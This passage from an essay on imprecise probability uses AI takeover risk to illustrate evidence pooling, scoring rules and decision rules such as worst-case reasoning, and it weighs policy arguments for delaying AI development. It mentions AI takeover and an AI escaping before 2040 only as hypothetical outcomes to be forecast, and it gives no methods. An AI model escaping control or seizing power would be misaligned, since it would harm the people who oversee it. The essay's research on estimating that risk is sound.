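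Lohn's conversion is one of several. Dividing C by C + N leaves out the expert's ignorance, so an expert with almost no evidence can get the same probability as one with complete evidence. Another common method splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes. It leaves the first triplet at 25% but turns the second into 0.001 + 0.498, or 49.9%. This method applies the principle of indifference again, so its answer would change if the expert divided "no catastrophe" into several outcomes.

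It's also hard to say what would make 0.003 the right amount of support against takeover, because arguments about AI can't be counted like the sides of a die. Lohn accepts that his measures, like probabilities, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". He therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

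### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines triplets from independent sources. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Neither reports any ignorance, but an analyst considers each of them only 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance. The first expert's triplet becomes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and the second's becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The table shows the product of each number in the first triplet and each number in the second.

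| | Second: for (0.06) | Second: against (0.24) | Second: ignorance (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: for (0.045)** | 0.0027, for | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0315, for |
| **First: against (0.255)** | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0612, against | 0.1785, against |
| **First: ignorance (0.7)** | 0.0420, for | 0.1680, against | 0.4900, ignorance |

The three cells that favour catastrophe add up to 0.0762, and the two conflicting cells add up to 0.0261. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − 0.0261, so the combined triplet is [0.078, 0.419, 0.503]. Belief in catastrophe is 7.8%, higher than either expert's, because the rule treats the experts as separate sources of support. If they had formed their opinions by reading the same articles, the rule would count those articles twice. In that case Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7].

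The combined Belief depends heavily on how ignorance is treated. If the same two experts had no evidence against catastrophe, their triplets would be [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], and their combined Belief would be 32%. If they were fully reliable and had no ignorance, it would be 4.2%. In that case the rule multiplies their odds, as if each expert had started at 50% and found independent evidence against catastrophe. The same calculation for answers of 0.1% and 25% gives 0.03%, far below both. That would be absurd if the two groups had read the same arguments and differed only in how persuasive they found them.

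Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who introduced fuzzy sets, objected that the rule also fails when sources strongly conflict. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a 1% chance to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that neither doctor rules out, so the rule discards the others and treats the tumour as certain, although both doctors considered it very unlikely.

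Forecasts about AI could conflict in the same way. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that progress will stall before AI systems become dangerous, and another is 99% sure that powerful systems will arrive and stay under control. If each gives the remaining 1% to takeover, the combined Belief in takeover is 100%.

A defender of the rule can reply that no sensible expert would completely rule out the other's main prediction. If an analyst considers each expert 90% reliable and treats the other 10% as ignorance, Belief in takeover falls from 100% to about 1%. But this means that a modest change in assumed reliability changes the answer by a factor of 100. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. With no discounting for reliability, it gives takeover a Belief of 0.01% and a Plausibility of 100%. This range correctly reflects the experts' disagreement but doesn't help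 Ana choose between them.

Analysts can also group similar experts before combining their answers. *Hierarchical Fusion of Expert Opinion in the TBM* (Ha-Duong, 2008) describes a procedure that doesn't give a view more weight because more experts share it. The paper applies it to 16 experts' opinions from 1995 about climate sensitivity, or how strongly the planet warms in response to greenhouse gases. The plausibility of a value below 1.5°C was lower in later research than in the 1995 opinions, but that of a value above 4.5°C was not. For AI risk, the procedure would keep the result from depending on how many superforecasters or members of the concerned group joined the panel, but somebody would have to decide who belonged to which group.

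### Can experts be rewarded for honest intervals?

Organisers can reward honest intervals for quantities they will later observe. For a 90% interval, a standard scoring rule adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the true value misses it, and a lower score is better. Someone who predicts 3 to 12 AI incidents next year scores 9 if there are 10 incidents, but 9 + 20 × 3 = 69 if there are 15. Her expected score is best if she reports the range that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of her probability distribution. But this requires her to have precise probabilities for the number of incidents. The rule also can't be used to score an interval of probabilities for takeover, because organisers can observe only whether takeover happens, not its probability.

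In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no scoring rule that gives a single real number is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities, meaning that no such rule makes an honest interval always strictly better than every other report. For example, suppose Ana reports 1–30%, and the organisers average the Brier scores of the two endpoints, where lower scores are better. She will score 0.735 if takeover happens and 0.045 if it doesn't. If she had reported 15.5%, she would have scored 0.714 or 0.024, which is better in both cases. If the organisers instead score only the endpoint that turns out to be closer to the truth, everybody can get a perfect score by reporting 0–100%.

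No scoring rule can give a strict incentive for honesty both to people with precise credences and to people with interval credences, at least if scores change smoothly with the forecast. A report about takeover has two possible scores, one if takeover happens and one if it doesn't. Suppose the rule gives people with precise credences a strict incentive to be honest. If some single number scores at least as well as an interval in both cases, nobody has a strict reason to report the interval. If no number does, someone with some precise credence would expect to score at least as well by reporting the interval, so she would no longer have a strict incentive to be honest.

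Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane offer a way around their result, which is to replace the single score with a series in which each later score only breaks ties in the earlier ones. This can make honest intervals strictly best for forecasters who judge each option by its worst expected score, but organisers would need to know that forecasters choose this way.

The theorem doesn't show that people should have precise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a belief from the procedure for eliciting it, and allows for beliefs that nobody can elicit precisely even in principle. A critic might still ask why Ana should have an imprecise credence if some number would be at least as accurate whatever happened. She could reply that a credence should also reflect the quality of her evidence. But she can't give that reply if she thinks accuracy is the only aim of credence, as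 the accuracy-based defence of the principal principle assumes.

Rewards for forecasts about 2100 would also come too late, so organisers have to rely mainly on experts' willingness to explain their intervals. Organisers should therefore ask for a reason for each endpoint.

### What to ask about takeover

A questionnaire should cover at least five things. Ana's answers here are invented.

| Item | Question | Ana's answer |
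|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What would have to happen? | AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, even if most people survive |
| Horizon | By when? | From October 2026 to the end of 2100 |
| Assumed policy | What will governments and companies do? | Continue current practices, with no new precautions |
| Range | What are the lowest and highest values you would defend, and your best single number if you have one? | 1–30%, no single number |
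| Meaning | What does the range represent? | Her evidence doesn't favour one value inside it over another |

Organisers need to define the outcome more exactly than they might expect. In the 2025 Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues counted global authoritarian lock-in and a million deaths as the same level of harm. They acknowledge that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. A question about takeover should also specify how long AI systems must have control and who would decide whether people had agreed to it.

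The study is a better model for the policy question, because experts gave separate answers with and without new precautions. An expert might say 1–30% without them and 0.3–12% with them. If she gave only one range, readers couldn't tell whether it was low because she considered AI safe or because she expected governments to prevent a disaster.

The last item is the one that surveys most often omit. Experts could choose from statements such as these:

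- takeover has an objective chance, which probably lies in this range;
- I have a definite credence, but I can't report it more exactly;
- my evidence doesn't favour any value in this range over another;
- reasonable people with my evidence could choose any value in this range.

An expert who chooses the first statement should also say how confident she is in the limits, as in the IDEA protocol. An expert who chooses the second might narrow the range after more thought. More thought about the same evidence shouldn't help an expert who chooses the third, so organisers could ask her what new evidence would help. An expert who chooses the fourth may still have a precise credence of her own and, if so, should give it.

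Organisers should also ask experts for Lohn's two judgements of the evidence, and for the main sources behind each answer, so that analysts can tell whether two experts are relying on the same articles. They should publish the individual answers alongside any pooled figure, because readers can't recover answers of 0.1% and 25% from a pooled 12.6%. Readers can then choose their own way of combining the answers, or decide not to combine them.

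## What should be done when the interval is wide?

Ana's questionnaire answer of 1–30%, with no single number, may describe her evidence honestly, but a government still has to decide whether to act on it. Elga argues that there is no acceptable rule for making decisions with such an interval, and that perfectly rational people therefore have precise credences.

### Two bets that guarantee a gain

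Suppose Ana's credence that an AI system will escape before 2040 is 10–80%. Someone offers her two bets, one immediately after the other, and describes both in advance.

| | Escape | No escape |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

If someone has a precise credence p in an escape, her expected gain in dollars is 15 − 25p from Bet A and 25p − 10 from Bet B. Bet A is worth taking if p is below 60%, and Bet B if p is above 40%, so she will always accept at least one. Ana's expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for Bet A and from −$7.50 to $10 for Bet B, so it seems reasonable to let her refuse either bet on its own. But if she refuses both, she gives up a certain $5. Elga thinks this can't be rational for someone who cares only about money and knows that her opinion about escapes won't change between the bets.

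Ana could avoid the problem by betting as if her credence were 45%, the midpoint of her interval. She would then accept both bets, but she would also have to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if an escape happens. If her evidence is too thin to support a credence of 45%, it also seems too thin to support that price.

She could instead let her first choice restrict her second. On one version, refusing Bet A removes every member of her representor below 60%, which leaves 60–80% and makes Bet B attractive. Elga objects that her opinion would then change without new evidence. By the same rule, someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho.

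Ana could also keep her credence and plan for the whole sequence of bets, so that if she refuses Bet A she commits herself to accepting Bet B. Elga compares her with someone who has the same credence but is offered only Bet B. Accepting it has the same consequences for both people, so he can't see why only Ana should have to accept. Some philosophers answer that a rational person sticks to her plans, since people who do so often end up better off. Elga finds it mysterious why this would apply to someone who doesn't mind breaking a plan.

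Elga (2012) later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, that his argument fails against someone who judges options by their worst expected payoff and thinks ahead. Ana can predict that if she accepts Bet A, she will accept Bet B too, because both bets together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone has a worst expected loss of $5. She can also predict that if she refuses Bet A, she will refuse Bet B. Accepting Bet A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she accepts it. But the same rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information.

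Others doubt that refusing both bets is always irrational. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if there were no good decision rule, imprecise credences could still describe belief correctly. People who can't rank two very different goods face similar trouble with sequences of choices, but we don't conclude that all goods must be comparable.

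### Three rules and a delay

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for choosing with a set of probability functions. Three of them matter most here:

- The worst-case rule (Γ-maximin) selects the option whose lowest expected payoff across the set is highest.
- E-admissibility permits any option that has the highest expected payoff according to at least one member of the set.
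- Maximality rejects an option only if every member ranks it below the same rival.

Suppose a government is considering a delay in AI development. A takeover would cause a loss of 100 units and has probability p without the delay. The delay causes a loss of 1 unit and halves the probability. The expected loss is 100p without the delay and 1 + 50p with it, so the delay is better if p is above 2%. The pooled answers from the 2023 study of opposed groups fell on either side of this threshold, at 12.6% and 1.8%, depending on the type of average.

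Suppose Ana advises the government and uses the interval of 0.5–21% derived from the illustrative ranges for Carlsmith's premises. The table includes a shorter delay, which causes a loss of 0.6 units and reduces the probability by a quarter.

| Probability without a delay | Expected cost: no delay | Expected cost: short delay | Expected cost: full delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
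| 2% | 2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 21% | 21 | 16.35 | 11.5 |

Under the worst-case rule, Ana compares the figures for 21% and recommends the full delay. E-admissibility and maximality permit both the full delay and no delay, because each has the lower expected loss under some of the probabilities in her set.

E-admissibility and maximality give different verdicts on the short delay. It is cheaper than no delay only when the probability is above 2.4%, and cheaper than the full delay only when the probability is below 1.6%. No single probability makes it the cheapest option, so E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality permits it because neither alternative is cheaper across the whole interval. A government might find it a sensible compromise, but Ana couldn't defend it by citing any single probability.

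The worst-case rule can require choosing an option that is not the best at any probability in the interval. In an example from Troffaes, a coin's chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 however the coin lands, another pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails, and a third pays 4 for tails and nothing for heads. The fixed payment has the best worst case, but whatever the chance of heads, at least one of the other two has a higher expected payoff.

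Troffaes assumes that a decision doesn't affect the probabilities, whereas a delay is meant to change them. Each member of Ana's set therefore needs one probability of takeover with the delay and another without it. The example assumes that the delay halves the risk. If a delay would instead help less careful developers catch up, so that on some members of her set it raises the probability of takeover from 21% to 31.5%, the delay's worst expected cost becomes 32.5. The worst-case rule then favours no delay, so being cautious doesn't always mean restricting AI.

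Elga's problem can also arise here. Suppose the government pays for the full delay in two instalments of 0.5, and gets no benefit unless it pays both. E-admissibility permits it to pay the first, because the delay is worth its full cost at a probability of 21%, and then to refuse the second, because finishing isn't worth another 0.5 at a probability of 0.5%. The government would then have spent 0.5 for nothing. Committing to the whole delay or to none of it prevents this, which is a good practical reason to plan over the sequence, even if Elga is right that a plan doesn't bind a person who no longer wants to follow it.

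### What can a government justify?

A government also has to justify its choice to the people it burdens. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples is a restriction on the open release of AI models. The government would have to explain to the people and companies who benefit from open models why a speculative risk requires them to give up those benefits. Citing some experts' estimate of 10% doesn't explain this if the experts can't say where the number comes from.

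Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of evidence on people who want to restrict freedom because the risk is high. These people must defend their estimates, including against the charge that they are inflated, while their opponents need not show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject restrictions on AI development, and they expect such restrictions to increase existential risk. They prefer policies compatible with a range of estimates that would help "even if the risk is negligible".

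A reader commenting on the essay replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader accepts their test for policies but wants to add that a policy should also help if the risk is high.

An example shows why both tests matter. Suppose better monitoring of AI systems costs 1 unit, saves 1.5 units by preventing ordinary cyberattacks, and reduces the probability of takeover by a tenth. Monitoring is better than doing nothing whatever the probability of takeover, so Ana, Ben and all three decision rules recommend it. But the government must still decide whether to add a delay. With monitoring in place, a delay is worthwhile if the probability of takeover without monitoring was above about 2.2%, and most of Ana's interval is above that figure. Policies that everyone can accept are a good place to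 start, but more may be needed.

Another commenter points out that a world without precautions is hard to define as a baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them. Any estimate of how much a policy would change the risk, such as the claim that a delay would halve it, therefore needs as much justification as the 0.5–21% interval.

### How low should the bar be?

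The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous, and criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious injustice. Price thinks the burden should likewise fall on people who want to set aside the existential risk from AI, and that they should have to meet a very high standard of proof.

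Price compares AI with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the species. Ben's 0.1% is 10,000 times higher. Price accepts that the probabilities are imprecise and contested, but says that this is common in risk management and that we have to work with them anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice.

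Price's position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it seems, because investigating a danger requires weaker evidence than restricting people's freedom does. Suppose a research programme costs 0.005 units and would reduce the probability of takeover by a tenth. It is worthwhile if that probability is above 0.05%, so even Ben should support it. He could still oppose the delay, which would be worthwhile only if the risk were 20 times higher than he thinks.

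In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) makes a similar argument for research and precaution. He thinks there is at least a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will build a superintelligence that we can't be confident humanity would survive, and that this is enough to warrant urgent attention. The 1% is the probability of building such a system, not of takeover. If one in ten such systems would take over, a 1% chance of building one would imply a 0.1% chance of takeover, the same as Ben's.

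Chappell asks people who dismiss the risk whether they think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. One commenter says it is negligible, but adds that even if the chance of superintelligence were 1%, he would not make AI safety a priority, because it isn't neglected and nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist yet. This is a disagreement about what research can achieve. If the programme above reduced the probability of takeover by only one part in 10,000, its benefits would exceed its cost only if that probability was above 50%.

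### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

If a larger loss always lowers the probability needed to justify acting, a large enough loss could justify almost anything. Philosophers call one version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens a harm so vast that handing over your wallet seems worthwhile even though you think he is almost certainly lying. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in arguments that count all the people who might ever live. If the loss from takeover were 100 million units instead of 100, the delay would be worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 50 million. Ben's estimate and both ends of Ana's interval would be far above that threshold, so narrowing the interval would not change the decision.

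Price answers that the objection isn't relevant to AI at present, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. That is a fair description of the estimates, since even the sceptical group in the 2023 study said 0.1%. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any of these numbers has a sound basis, and a larger number isn't necessarily better supported. Very large stakes also affect both sides of the comparison. A 1 in 10 million chance that a delay would cause a takeover adds 10 units to the expected loss from delaying. A government that takes one tiny probability seriously has to look for others, and may have no good way to compare them.

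### What risk would a planner accept?

The delay example treats the loss from takeover as a fixed number and leaves out the benefits of advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026) include them in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask what risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for the faster growth from AI that fully automates human labour. In one version, consumption grows by 30% a year if the AI is safe and by 1.75% a year if nobody builds it, and the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

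If W₀ is total welfare without the AI, W₁ is total welfare with safe AI and extinction counts as zero, the planner is indifferent when W₀ = (1 − p)W₁. The highest risk she would accept is therefore

p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

The risk she would accept depends heavily on her risk aversion, which also determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a coefficient of 1, she would accept about 45%. With 1.5 she would accept 0.28%, and with 2 only about 0.001%. When the coefficient is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can become, however rich people are. If people today are already close to that limit, faster growth can add little compared with what extinction would destroy.

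These figures also depend on how far today's consumption is above the level at which life would be no better than extinction. Working backwards from Growiec and Prettner's results puts today's consumption at about 47,000 times that level. If it were only 20 times that level, their formula would give a tolerance of about 14% for a coefficient of 1.5 and 2.7% for a coefficient of 2. This calculation does not appear in their paper, but it shows that ordinary risk aversion alone does not produce the very low tolerances.

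To compare her interval with these results, Ana has to convert the probability of takeover into a probability of extinction. If three in ten takeovers would kill everybody, her interval of 0.5–21% for takeover becomes 0.15–6.3% for extinction. On Growiec and Prettner's figures, a planner with a coefficient of 1 would build the AI at any probability in that range, and one with a coefficient of 2 would refuse at any of them. The interval affects the decision only for the planner with a coefficient of 1.5, whose limit of 0.28% lies inside it. The comparison leaves out the harm of takeovers that people survive, and including it would make all three planners more cautious.

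Growiec and Prettner also warn that the real decision may fall to a few political leaders and company executives who are unusually willing to take risks. Even if the planner's calculation were correct, it wouldn't show that these people have the right to choose a level of risk for everyone else.

### Would a precise probability settle the matter?

Suppose new evidence convinced everybody that the probability of takeover without a delay was exactly 5%, and that the delay would halve it. The expected loss would then be 3.5 units with the delay and 5 without it, so all three decision rules would favour the delay. Ana and Ben would no longer disagree in this example, because their disagreement was about the probability.

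A smaller change in the interval might not affect the decision. If Ana lowered the bottom of her interval from 0.5% to Ben's 0.1%, or raised it to 1.5%, the rules' results for the delay would not change. All three rules would require the full delay if the bottom rose above 2%, and none would permit it if the top fell below 2%. For this decision, she should look for evidence that would move one end of the interval past that threshold.

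If the interval includes 2%, two people can both accept it and still choose differently. One may follow the worst-case rule and recommend the delay. The other may judge each option by its best expected result and recommend no delay, because 0.5 is less than 1.25. They differ in their attitude to ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an option risky if its outcomes have known probabilities, and ambiguous if those probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Growiec and Prettner's planners differ in their attitude to risk, so they would disagree about what to do even if the probability were known to be 5%.

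The objection from legitimacy might also remain. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unjustified numbers would still apply to a 5% estimate that came from averaging experts' guesses, though not to one based on evidence a sceptic could check. Even with a well-supported 5%, a government would need to explain why developers and users of open models should bear most of the burden of a delay that protects everyone.
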